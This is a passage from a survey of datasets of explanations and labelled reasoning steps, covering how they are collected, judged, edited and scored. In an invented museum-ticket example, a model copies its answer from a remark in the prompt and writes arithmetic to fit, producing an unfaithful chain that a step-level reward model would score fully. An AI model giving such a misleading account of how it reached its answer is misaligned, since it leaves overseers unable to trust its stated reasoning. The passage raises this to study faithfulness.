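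The 28 label-specific templates mentioned earlier remained common after the replacements. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), who identified them in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, considered them a "natural consequence of the task" rather than a fault in the data.

The two lists differ in what a worker has to fill in. For most of the 56 filtered templates, the worker only has to copy in the premise, the hypothesis or both. For a template from the other list, such as "X is another form of Y", the worker has to find the two things whose relation decides the label. Entailment often depends on this kind of relation, so good explanations of it will tend to sound alike. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore argue that researchers should not discard explanations merely for following a template. They cite the GLUCOSE paper, which presents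 a collection of explanations for events in stories and says that explanations should not be entirely free-form.

The argument seems right for natural language inference, but if each template belongs to one label, the phrasing still reveals the label whether or not the content is correct. Models also learn the phrasing. According to the review, those trained on e-SNLI write template-like explanations for defeasible inference too. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore want dataset creators to document the templates, so that others know a model may have learned the pattern rather than the reasons.

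### Judging and editing

People can catch faults that automatic checks miss. For *WinoWhy*, Zhang, Zhao and Song (2020) collected explanations for the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to. In "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry", the pronoun refers to the fish, but changing "hungry" to "tasty" makes it refer to the worm. Five workers explained each answer, giving 1,365 reasons, and five workers then judged each reason. The researchers accepted the 992 reasons that at least four of the five judges found plausible. More than a quarter of the reasons failed this check. The explanations in CoS-E and e-SNLI did not all go through such a check.

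Zhang and colleagues also wanted bad explanations, to test whether models can distinguish them from good ones. They reused the reasons people had given for the opposite question in each pair, and used GPT-2, an early language model, to generate five more for every question. Workers voted on all of these. Reasons with four or five votes became positive examples (1,270), those with one vote or none became negative examples (1,595), and the researchers left out the rest.

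Some reasons applied to both questions in a pair. "Only small objects can fit into large objects" explains equally well why a trophy is too large for a suitcase and why the suitcase is too small. Judges found it plausible in both cases, but it does not favour either answer. Asking judges whether a reason is plausible will not catch this problem. They would have to see both questions and say whether the reason applies to only one.

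Wiegreffe and Marasović call WinoWhy's method collect-and-judge. They recommend a further step, collect-and-edit, in which a second person can correct an explanation instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Editing saves explanations that are nearly right and makes the dataset less dependent on one writer's habits. The unedited versions can also serve as examples of bad explanations.

The evidence cited for editing is mostly indirect, from studies in which people edited descriptions of tables, highlights on web pages, and hypotheses for natural language inference. Edited hypotheses had fewer accidental patterns that give away the label than hypotheses written from scratch. Free-text explanations may well benefit in the same way, but an editor is also likely to keep the main idea of the original explanation. The final text then combines two people's reasons, and the dataset may not show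 who contributed what.

Dataset builders can also select and train the writers. For VCR, a set of questions about images, annotators had to pass an exam that included writing a question, an answer and an explanation. The lead researcher reviewed work every 48 hours and gave feedback, and trusted workers rated about one task in 50. The explanations average 16 words, and almost all of them are unique. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend the VCR guidelines as a model of quality control.

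### Whether the explainer agrees with the label

The VCR annotators explained answers they had written themselves, but workers on CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI had to explain a label they were given, even if they thought it was wrong or saw a case for another one. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe an explanation by someone unsure of the label as "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". They cite studies showing that people disagree about labels in natural language inference and other tasks. Ideally, the same person would choose the label and explain it. If the labels already exist, researchers can at least ask annotators whether they agree with them.

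Tan points out that people can also write explanations for incorrect labels, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence that its writer agrees with the label. An explanation can also fail when the label is correct. In one of his examples from e-SNLI, the premise describes bikers on a stone road with spectators watching, and the hypothesis is that the bikers are on a stone road. The worker explained that the spectators imply a bike competition, which has nothing to do with the hypothesis.

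Agreement does not guarantee that people report their actual reasons either. Tan cites the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people's accounts of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. He also cites work on admissions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on factors such as race. Annotators who explain a label they chose themselves give a justification they accept, while workers explaining someone else's label may not. But even a justification the annotator accepts may not be what led to the choice.

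Several newer datasets let annotators choose their own labels, and include their disagreements. For *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Nan-Jiang Jiang and colleagues (2023) had people label 122 inference pairs and explain their choices. The resulting dataset, LiveNLI, has 1,415 explanations, at least ten per pair. Some annotators chose different labels because they interpreted a sentence differently, and some chose the same label for different reasons. Neither kind of variation would be visible with only one explanation per pair.

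Disagreement can also come from mistakes, which Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate from real differences of opinion in *VariErr NLI* (2024). Four annotators labelled 500 pairs and wrote 1,933 explanations. Each annotator then judged whether every explanation, including their own, was a valid reason for its label. If an annotator later rejects their own explanations for a label, the label was probably a mistake. If the annotator still accepts them, the disagreement is probably real, even if the other three reject them.

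*LiTEx*, by Pingjun Hong and colleagues (2025), sorts a subset of the existing e-SNLI explanations by the kind of reasoning they use, to study cases in which people agree on the label but give different reasons for it. The e-SNLI workers had not chosen their labels, so the results show the different ways in which people defend a label assigned to them. In LiveNLI and VariErr NLI, people explain labels they chose themselves.

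### Explanations written by models

WinoWhy already included some explanations generated by GPT-2. In one of its questions, Bob has paid for Charlie's college education, and the "He" in "He is very grateful" refers to Charlie. GPT-2 suggested the reason "he's the one who's given him the money to do so", which reverses who paid, and only one of five judges accepted it. All five accepted another GPT-2 suggestion, "we feel grateful for the help from others". Most of its other suggestions were poor.

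Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues (2022), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, found that crowdworkers often preferred explanations written by GPT-3 to the crowdsourced ones in existing datasets. GPT-3's explanations could still be better at supporting the label and adding new information. The researchers therefore asked people which explanations were acceptable, and used their judgements to train a filter that chose among several GPT-3 explanations.

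This is the collect-and-judge method with a model writing the explanations. People choose which explanations to keep but no longer write them, so the explanations show what reasons people accept, not what reasons they would have given. The training explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote for *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, described earlier, are even further removed from human reasons, because the researchers filtered them by whether the answer was correct. An explanation that leads to the right answer can still contain a false step.

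Model-written explanations can still be useful for training, and they may be better written than much of CoS-E. If they are used as gold explanations, the dataset needs to record which model wrote them, what label that model was given and what the human checkers had to decide. Without that record, a researcher who finds that a new model's explanation closely matches the gold one cannot tell whether the new model agrees with people or resembles another language model.

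## How fact chains, graphs and entailment trees are collected

The designers of a structured dataset decide in advance how much of the inference annotators have to spell out. In the simplest designs, the explanation is a pair of facts, and readers have to work out how they combine. In an entailment tree, every intermediate conclusion is a separate sentence, placed above the statements it follows from. Spelling out more of the inference takes more time and training, so the most explicit datasets tend to be small.

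### Two-fact chains

Annotators normally explain an existing question and answer, but in *QASC* (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers put the explanation together before writing the question. Each worker received a seed fact, one of 928 school-science statements that the researchers had selected by hand. The worker then searched 17 million sentences from the web for a second fact to combine with it.

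One seed fact is that differential heating of air produces wind. A worker paired it with the fact that wind is used to produce electricity, and concluded that differential heating of air can be harnessed to produce electricity. The worker then turned that conclusion into a multiple-choice question about what differential heating of air can be harnessed for.

The word "wind" links the two facts but appears in neither the conclusion nor the question. Automated checks enforced this, because a reader who saw the link in the question would know what to look up. Workers also had to write questions that at least one of two question-answering programs answered incorrectly. Five other workers then tried to answer each question, and the researchers dropped any that two or more got wrong or considered unanswerable. They later restored most of the dropped questions with new wrong choices, and the finished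 dataset has 9,980 questions.

Because annotators wrote each question from its explanation, they did not have to justify an answer they doubted. But a reader may be able to answer the question without the explanation. Khot and colleagues analysed 50 questions and found that 7 needed only one of the two facts and 4 needed neither, so about a fifth of the gold explanations in this small sample included at least one fact the question did not require.

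QASC has one explanation per question, although other pairs of facts might explain the answer equally well. *Learning to Explain* (Jhamtani and Clark, 2020) therefore collected more explanations for the same questions in a dataset called eQASC. A program searched the 17 million sentences for 20 facts that matched the question and answer. For each fact, it looked for up to four partner facts. A partner had to contain a word from the first fact that was not in the question or answer, and a word from the question or answer that was not in the first fact. The program kept the ten best-matching pairs.

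Shared words do not guarantee that two facts form an argument. One question asks what eats krill and plankton, and the answer is sponges. The candidates included these two chains:

- Filter feeders eat krill and plankton, and sponges are filter feeders.
- Whales eat krill and plankton, which are tiny animals, and sponges contain microscopic animals.

Three workers judged each chain. They saw the question and the correct answer, and decided whether the two facts together were a reasonable chain of reasoning for that answer. They could also reply that one fact alone was enough or that the facts did not justify the answer. The researchers counted a chain as invalid if the workers reached no majority. Of the 98,780 chains, 25,947 (about 26%) were valid.

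The other 73,000 or so are bad explanations of correct answers, which few datasets contain. Jhamtani and Clark trained a classifier without them, using QASC's gold chains as good examples and chains for wrong answers as bad ones, and it performed significantly worse. Chains for wrong answers may differ from bad chains for correct answers in ways that make them less useful as bad examples.

The judgements are not very reliable. Agreement between workers was 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one accepted chain, the support for the claim that tadpoles undergo metamorphosis is that a tadpole changes into a frog and that the frog is a totem of metamorphosis, but the fact about totems has nothing to do with biology.

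Workers may also have accepted some chains because they knew the conclusion was true. Jhamtani and Clark suggest that workers may mark one chain valid but would not do so for another with the same pattern, and they attribute the difference to context. In the first chain, cells contain nuclei and proteins are in cells, so proteins are in nuclei. In the second, smog contains ozone and particulates are in smog, so particulates are in ozone. But the pattern does not guarantee the conclusion in either case, and a simpler explanation is that people know there are proteins in nuclei. If so, "valid" can mean little more than that the conclusion is true and the facts are on the right subject.

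The search also missed valid chains. Every QASC question has at least one by design, yet for 24% of the questions none of the program's ten candidates was valid. The researchers also applied the procedure to OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, and took the two best candidates for each question. Only 9.5% of those 998 chains were valid. Unlike the QASC questions, the OpenBookQA questions had not been written from facts in the collection, so the collection may have contained no explanation for some of them.

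### Chains and steps for questions about texts

HotpotQA is a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions require combining information from two Wikipedia pages. Jhamtani and Clark give the example "What nationality was James Miller's wife?", which requires finding out who she was and then where she came from. HotpotQA marks the sentences that support each answer, but not how they combine. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) repeats the criticism that selecting these sentences cannot test reasoning, because it is a yes-or-no decision for each sentence.

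*R4C* (2019) adds the missing part by requiring a system to give a derivation as well as an answer. Crowdworkers wrote reference derivations for existing questions, with each step a simple subject-verb-object statement. For the question about James Miller, one statement would name his wife and another would give her nationality. Her name appears in both statements and connects them.

The online catalogue's *Structured Explanations* page lists 45 annotators for R4C and three derivations for each of its 4,588 questions. With three derivations for comparison, a good explanation is less likely to be marked wrong because one worker expressed it differently. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset* describes R4C as too small to train a system that both answers and explains, which leaves evaluation as its main use.

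In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) compare several structured datasets by how much of the inference they make explicit. Among those built by crowdworkers, only StrategyQA has an explicit order of steps, with references such as "#2" showing which earlier answer a step needs. In R4C, the reader has to work this out from the shared names.

The steps in StrategyQA are questions, so the explanation is closer to a plan than to an argument. Readers can check whether the plan makes sense, but to find a false intermediate conclusion they first have to answer the questions using the accompanying Wikipedia paragraphs. The catalogue lists 54 annotators for the dataset.

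QED describes one short inference in much more detail. If the explanation of the theme song question is wrong, the error must be in one of the explanation's three parts. For instance, the annotator may have chosen the wrong sentence or treated two different songs as the same one.

Three of the researchers annotated all 8,991 QED questions. They may have done this instead of using crowdworkers because deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing can take some knowledge of linguistics. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe QED's explanation format as linguistically motivated. The format suits questions whose answer is already in the passage, but it has no obvious place for outside facts like the one that links air and electricity in QASC.

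### Explanation graphs linked by shared words

Answering school science questions often requires many outside facts. *WorldTree* (2018) presents explanations for about 1,680 questions, nearly all the publicly available US science exam questions for grades 3 to 5. The catalogue lists four annotators, all from the research team. The facts are rows in tables, and each table covers one kind of knowledge. *Red Dragon AI at TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task* (2019) gives the example of "Grass snakes live in grass", which is split across three cells in a table about habitats.

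If two questions depend on the same fact, their explanations can contain the same row, so a program can recognise the match. Each fact also has a role. Central facts state the core concept, grounding facts connect it to the particular question, and "lexical glue" connects facts that would otherwise have no words in common. *Ranking Facts for Explaining Answers to Elementary Science Questions* (2021) explains that glue is necessary because every fact in an explanation has to share words with the question, the answer or another fact, and the facts together have to form a coherent text. If one fact mentions "heat" and the next "thermal energy", the annotator has to add a third fact equating them, which most people would leave out. Explanations contain from 1 to 21 facts.

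The resulting structure is called an explanation graph, but its links come from the shared words, and annotators did not draw them. The second version of WorldTree averages 5.6 facts per explanation, and Dalvi and colleagues estimate that shared words create about nine links among them. Such a link can mean little, since the facts in the whale and sponge chain also share words. *Ranking Facts* notes that the facts are in a logical reading order, but that order does not show which facts combine or what follows from them.

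The second version has roughly 9,000 facts in 82 tables, according to *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021). The training, development and test sets listed there add up to 4,376 questions, but Wiegreffe and Marasović give the total as 5,100.

WorldTree therefore contains more of the necessary knowledge than StrategyQA but less of the reasoning. It lists, as true sentences, nearly everything a child would need to know to answer the question, but the reader still has to work out how they combine into an argument.

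### Building an entailment tree

For EntailmentBank, Dalvi and colleagues had annotators assemble arguments using facts from WorldTree. They selected 1,840 questions at random from the 7,787 in ARC, a collection of school science exam questions, and trained three graduate and undergraduate students to write an entailment tree for each.

One question describes a student who leaves a chocolate bar in the sun and asks which property of the bar changed as it melted. The answer is its shape. In the tree below, each statement follows from the statements indented directly beneath it. The wording is lightly edited.

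- The shape of chocolate changes when the chocolate melts.
  - Chocolate in the solid state has definite shape.
    - Matter in the solid phase has definite shape.
    - Chocolate is a kind of solid substance.
      - Chocolate is usually a solid.
      - Chocolate is a kind of substance.
  - Melted chocolate will have variable shape.
    - Matter in the liquid phase has variable shape.
    - Chocolate changes from a solid to a liquid when it melts.
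      - Melting means changing from a solid to a liquid by increasing heat energy.
      - Chocolate melts in sunlight.

The top line is the hypothesis, which restates the question and answer in one sentence. The six statements with nothing beneath them are the starting facts, and the other four are intermediate conclusions. With five steps, the tree is larger than average.

To help annotators find the starting facts, two classifiers scored every fact in the collection. Both were trained on WorldTree's records of which facts belong to which questions. The annotation tool combined the top 20 facts from each classifier into a ranked pool. The annotator first moved promising facts to an "explanatory worksheet" and sorted them into categories such as core facts and grounding facts, much like WorldTree's roles.

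Next, the annotator usually built the tree from the bottom up. In the chocolate example, this would mean combining "chocolate is usually a solid" with "chocolate is a kind of substance", writing the conclusion, and using it in the next step. Annotators continued until a conclusion answered the question. If the pool lacked a fact they needed, such as a detail specific to the question, they could add it.

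The guidelines required each step to be a single inference, such as applying one rule or combining two facts. Each conclusion had to be something "a person would typically infer" from the statements directly beneath it. The whole tree was supposed to include everything a young child would need to know. A different annotator then reviewed the steps one at a time and suggested edits. This resembles the collect-and-edit method that Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend for free text. Dalvi and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers changed a step.

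The whole process took about 20 minutes per question and about 600 paid hours in total. The trees average 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps. Half have only one or two steps, and the longest has 17. There are 5,881 steps in all, so each took about six minutes to write and review.

Most steps are simple. The researchers examined 100 of them and found that about a third apply a rule stated in one sentence to the facts in another. For example, two species with similar characteristics may share a common ancestor, and rhinoceroses and horses have similar characteristics, so they might share one. Other steps substitute a specific thing for a general one, such as a mirror for a reflective object. In *METGEN*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) calculate from this analysis that three types (substitution, applying a rule and combining details) account for over 90% of the steps.

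Even this much detail leaves small gaps. The first step in the chocolate example drops a qualification, going from chocolate "usually" being solid to chocolate being a kind of solid substance. The last step assumes that going from a definite to a variable shape counts as a change of shape. Both steps meet a standard based on what people typically infer, but wouldn't be acceptable in a formal proof. The tree at least makes the dropped "usually" easy to spot.

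The same facts can also be arranged into more than one valid tree. Hong and colleagues point out that a step with three or more starting statements can be split into several valid steps with two each. For the chocolate question, Dalvi and colleagues show a model-generated tree that has the same starting facts but different intermediate conclusions, and they consider it equally valid. EntailmentBank has only one tree per question, which makes a model's tree harder to score because it can differ from the reference tree and still be valid.

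An entailment tree can also be correct without being useful to a reader. A person asked about the chocolate would not begin by saying that chocolate is a substance, and a good answer might be a single sentence from the middle of the tree. Researchers can use EntailmentBank to examine whether a conclusion follows, but it is a poor guide to what people would say.

### Graphs checked without seeing the answer

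The reviewers of EntailmentBank and the workers who judged eQASC knew what each explanation was supposed to prove. Saha, Yadav and colleagues (2021) hid this from the people who checked their dataset, ExplaGraphs. Each item has a belief, an argument and a stance label for whether the argument supports or counters the belief. The explanation is a graph of short phrases (concepts) connected by labelled arrows (edges).

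Crowdworkers first wrote pairs of beliefs and arguments on 71 debate topics, such as school uniforms and zoos. In later rounds, they had several attempts to write a pair whose stance a trained model would get wrong. The aim was to collect pairs that depend on unstated knowledge, because a graph adds little when the argument is already fully explicit.

Other tasks then asked workers to build the graphs, which had to meet several conditions:

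- between three and eight edges, each labelled with one of 28 relations, such as "causes" or "not capable of";
- no more than three words per concept;
- at least two concepts from the belief and two from the argument;
- all parts connected, with no loops.

A program in the worker's browser checked these conditions before submission, and workers could click a button to see the graph they had built so far. In one example, the belief is that factory farming should not be banned, and the argument is that it feeds millions. The graph contains the claims that factory farming causes food, that millions desire food and that factory farming is necessary. The edge "necessary; not desires; banned" links these claims to the belief. The concepts "food" and "necessary" appear in neither the belief nor the argument, and about 79% of the graphs contain such added concepts.

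The browser could check a graph's form but not whether the graph made sense, so three other workers judged each one. They saw the belief and the graph, but not the argument or the stance, and decided whether the graph supported the belief, countered it or was incorrect. A graph passed if the majority answer matched the stance.

This is a stricter test than asking whether an explanation seems reasonable. In WinoWhy, a reason that fitted two opposite answers passed that check, but a verifier shown a graph that fitted both stances equally well would have no basis for choosing the right one. Saha and colleagues found that supporting and countering graphs use positive and negative relations in broadly similar proportions, so verifiers were unlikely to have guessed the stance from the number of negative relations.

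Verifiers did not see the argument, so they could not tell whether the graph represented it fairly. The browser required the graph to include two concepts from the argument, but a worker could include them and still make a different case for the same stance.

All the graphs had passed the browser's checks, but only 67% passed the first verification. The rest went to another worker, who saw the graph, the verifiers' verdict and the correct stance, and could add, remove or replace facts. After one round of repairs, 81% of the graphs were correct, and after a second, 90% were. The dataset has 3,166 items, with two graphs for each item in the test set.

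ExplaGraphs paid workers 45 cents to create or repair a graph and 10 cents to verify one. If each verification task covered a single graph, a graph that passed immediately cost 75 cents, including three verifications, and repairing and re-verifying it once added another 75 cents. The target wage was $12 to $15 an hour, so 45 cents corresponds to about two minutes of work. At the same wage, the 20 minutes for an entailment tree would cost $4 to $5. The ExplaGraphs prices exclude bonuses and the time researchers spent checking early graphs and giving workers personal feedback.

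### What structure adds and what it demands

The table compares the datasets roughly in order of how much reasoning they contain. ExplaGraphs is last because it is a different kind of dataset, with graphs that show relations between concepts instead of steps between sentences.

| Dataset | What the explanation makes explicit | Average size | Items | Annotators and reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
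| QASC | Two facts and their conclusion | 2 facts | 9,980 questions | 62 people |
| eQASC | The same, with a verdict on each chain | 2 facts | 98,780 chains | Program, then 3 judges per chain |
| R4C | Simple statements linked by shared names | 2.4 facts | 4,588 questions, 3 derivations each | 45 people |
| StrategyQA | Which step uses which earlier answer | 2.9 facts | 2,780 questions | 54 people |
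| QED | How the question's wording matches the passage | 1 sentence, with links and a pattern | 8,991 questions | 3 researchers |
| WorldTree V2 | Facts needed, linked by shared words | 5.6 facts | 4,376 or 5,100 questions | Experts |
| EntailmentBank | Every intermediate conclusion and its grounds | 7.6 statements, 3.2 steps | 1,840 trees | 3 trained students; about 600 hours |
| ExplaGraphs | A named relation for every link | 4.3 edges | 3,166 items | 198 people; 45 cents to write a graph |

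All of these datasets are from 2021 or earlier. The newest dataset listed on the *Structured Explanations* page is COPA-SSE, from 2022, but the page omits EntailmentBank and ExplaGraphs, so it is weak evidence that no newer datasets exist.

The clearest benefit of structure is that people can locate a mistake. A reader who doubts the chocolate explanation can object to the step that drops "usually" and accept everything else. A worker repairing a graph can replace one edge. In WinoWhy, where the reasons are free text, judges could only accept or reject a whole reason. Structure also allows automatic checks that have no equivalent for free text, such as detecting a loop or a disconnected statement without interpreting the text.

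Explanations can pass those checks and still be wrong. The 67% figure means that a third of the graphs had the right form but failed to convey the right stance. In eQASC, about three quarters of the chains that satisfied the word-overlap rules were invalid.

The drawback is that annotators have to fit their reasoning into the prescribed form. Someone who thinks that necessary things should not be banned has to write that "necessary" does "not desire" "banned". QASC requires two facts even when one would do, and WorldTree requires "glue" facts that a reader does not need. Readers can usually work out what the annotator meant, but a model trained on these explanations may also learn the awkward wording and unnecessary facts.

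Annotators also need to be screened or trained. Saha and colleagues tested applicants on individual facts before letting them build a trial graph, and reserved repairs for the workers whose graphs had most often passed. QED, WorldTree and EntailmentBank used only a few experts or trained annotators. This probably improves the quality of each explanation, but it makes the dataset depend on a few people's habits. EntailmentBank has one annotator for about every 600 trees and QED one for every 3,000 questions. As with free text, models may learn the annotators' habits, such as how finely they divide an argument and which facts they consider too obvious to state.

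## Reasoning steps labelled as correct or incorrect

In most of the datasets described so far, a person writes the explanation and researchers compare a model's explanation with it. In many newer datasets, a language model writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text before its answer, and people or programs label the steps as correct or incorrect. The eQASC workers had earlier judged chains that a program put together, but they gave one verdict for a whole chain.

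### From written solutions to labelled ones

The change is easiest to follow in mathematics. In 2017, Wang Ling and colleagues released AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems with written solutions. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that it contains about 101,000 problems, collected partly automatically and partly through crowdsourcing. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math problems with step-by-step solutions written by people.

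As with entailment trees, a correct solution can take different steps from the stored one, so researchers usually check only the final number, which a program can do.

A solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, though. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check each step of solutions by Qwen and Llama models. The experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that had the right answer, and in 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

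### What a step label records

A reasoning step is correct if it is true and follows from what comes before it, regardless of who or what produced it. Plausibility depends on what readers find convincing, and faithfulness depends on how the model reached its output.

An invented example separates the three. Museum tickets cost £12, and children get a third off. What do two adults and three children pay? The answer is £48. Suppose two models write these chains:

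| Step | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two adults pay 2 × £12 = £24. | Two adults pay 2 × £12 = £24. |
| 2 | A child pays £12 − £4 = £8. | A child pays £12 ÷ 3 = £4. |
| 3 | Three children pay 3 × £8 = £24. | Three children pay 3 × £4 = £12. |
| 4 | The total is £24 + £24 = £48. | The total is £24 + £12 = £36. |

The first model's prompt also mentioned that a teacher got £48. Suppose the model copied its answer from this remark, as it would have done with any other number, and wrote the calculation to fit. All four steps would still be correct, and most readers would find them convincing. But the chain would be unfaithful, because it presents the arithmetic as the source of the answer and leaves out the teacher. Even an annotator who saw the remark could not tell from the chain whether the model had relied on it. To find out, researchers would have to change the remark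 and see whether the answer changed too.

The second model was given no such remark, and it calculated its answer by the steps it wrote. It charged each child a third of the price instead of taking a third off, and this mistake produced the answer of £36. An annotator would mark step 2 as incorrect, but the chain is faithful. A hurried reader might also find it plausible, since the arithmetic in every line is right.

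The label on step 2 does not show that this step caused the wrong answer. A third model, told that the teacher got £36, could have worked backwards to the same four lines. Its chain would be unfaithful but would get the same labels, because the text is the same. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists checked solutions by frontier models and recorded the first false step. The paper states that this step need not be the one most responsible for the final answer.

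### PRM800K

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected step labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They compared it with an outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether a whole solution is correct, usually judged by its final answer. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Human labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they would not favour one route.

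The labels are "positive", "neutral" and "negative", and the paper describes "neutral" in two ways. In the main text, it is for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones. In the appendix, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative. By these definitions, repeating that tickets cost £12 would be neutral. The labels also cover more than correctness, because a true result that takes a page of algebra to check would be negative.

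Later work makes similar distinctions. *VersaPRM* (2025) labels a redundant but correct step "OK" instead of "GOOD", and a step that takes extensive effort to verify "BAD". *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) scores correctness and progress separately. A model can get high correctness scores for restating the problem and listing its constraints without getting closer to an answer.

For about 95% of PRM800K, labellers stopped at the first negative step. The second ticket chain would get one positive label, one negative label and no labels for steps 3 and 4. Lightman and colleagues did this to limit labelling costs and simplify the comparison with outcome labels.

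The full release has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Removing quality-control items and steps that a labeller could not finish leaves about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. For most of the data, the researchers chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their best reward model rated highly. Only 14% of the solutions therefore reach the correct answer, although 73% of the steps are correct.

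Before starting the main phase, labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. This measures agreement with the researchers but not among the labellers. The threshold also allows a fair number of doubtful labels.

The resulting process reward model was better than the outcome model at choosing among many candidate solutions, and picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. Lightman and colleagues also see a safety benefit, because this training directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse. But it judges only the written steps, so the first ticket chain would earn full marks even though its answer came from the teacher's remark.

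### ProcessBench

PRM800K is mainly a training set, while ProcessBench, from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests whether a model can find errors in another model's solution. It has 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, with 400 for GSM8K problems and 1,000 each for MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Each solution's label is the position of its earliest error, or −1 if there is none.

In one solution, the task is to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and arrives at cos(−28°). Its next step, cos(−28°) = cos 28°, is true but, after the earlier error, doesn't help solve the original problem. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because it is debatable whether later steps like this one are correct.

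The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and passed an exam. They still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution, and the researchers added a fourth and fifth if needed, until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three of the five annotators agreed.

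Annotators agreed much more often on error-free solutions than on flawed ones. Among the solutions that remained in the dataset, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the error-free GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. These figures overstate how easy the task is, because the solutions that were hardest to agree on were removed.

The score combines the accuracy a on flawed solutions, where the model has to give the exact position, with the accuracy b on error-free ones:

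F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that calls every solution correct has a = 0 and so scores 0. When ProcessBench was released in December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9, so room for improvement was already limited. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) left ProcessBench out of their tests in *Reasoning Jury* because its solutions are much shorter than the reasoning they wanted to examine.

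### REVEAL

Outside mathematics, a reasoning step can fail because a fact is wrong or because the inference is invalid. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) presents REVEAL, a dataset that labels these two kinds of error separately. It contains answers by GPT-3, Flan-PaLM and Flan-UL2 to general-knowledge questions, including some from StrategyQA.

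Annotators first decided whether each step was relevant to the question and whether it stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. For facts, they compared the step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and judged whether these fully supported, partly supported or contradicted it, or did none of these. For inferences, they assumed the stated facts were true and judged whether the step followed.

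One example is a reasoning chain that compares the populations of Texas and California. It gives a wrong figure for Texas, then concludes from the two figures that Texas has more people. REVEAL labels the inference correct because it follows from the figures given, while the wrong figure fails a separate check against Wikipedia. With a single correct-or-incorrect label, annotators would have to decide whether the false figure also makes the conclusion wrong.

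Thirteen annotators did most of the labelling, with five labelling each item. Their agreement was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences, where 0 is chance. The 18% of answers with a step whose label no three annotators agreed on went into a separate set of borderline cases. The main set has 1,002 answers with 3,360 steps, and only 200 of the answers are correct in every step.

A step can be true even if the Wikipedia paragraphs don't support it. Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. In most of those cases, the paragraphs were on the right subject, but a reader needed further knowledge to confirm the step. The low number of fully correct answers is therefore partly due to which paragraphs the search found.

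Every annotator also wrote a short justification for each label. REVEAL is thus an explanation dataset in the older sense too, except that people explain their verdict on a step instead of the answer to a question.

The REVEAL paper tested models that are now old. PaLM 2 was best at judging inferences, with a score of 77.6 out of 100. A smaller classifier trained on natural language inference was best at deciding whether a paragraph supported a fact, with 88.4, but scored only 47.3 on inferences, apparently because its training on simple factual claims did not carry over to judging arguments.

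### Harder and broader benchmarks

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends step labelling to olympiad problems set in 2024 or later, most of which require a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps, and each solution went through three rounds of review. The work took more than 500 hours, an average of at least 16 minutes per step.

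Their standard is stricter than that of the earlier datasets. A step is incorrect if it contains a mistake, depends on an earlier mistake or lacks sufficient justification. In the second ticket chain, steps 2, 3 and 4 would all be incorrect, even though 3 × £4 is £12. This standard suits competition marking, where one gap can invalidate a proof, but it means the 780 incorrect steps can't be counted as 780 separate errors.

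Verifiers do much worse on harder problems. At finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Weak verifiers tend to accept nearly every step. In one proof, Gemini showed that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere, and the model checking the proof did not flag the error.

Stronger models do far better when they judge every step. Pandit and colleagues applied the ProcessBench formula to single steps and reported a score of 85.8 for GPT-5. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues reported 85.3 for GPT-5.4 with the original prompt. With their own prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. They also used DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long chains from science, coding and general reasoning.

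The same researchers tested whether it helps a model to know what is wrong with a step, which a step label doesn't record, as well as where the error is. They had a model retry 877 solutions in which their system had found defects. The model got 71.2% right when given only the locations of the defects, and 76.2% when also given a written diagnosis and a severity rating.

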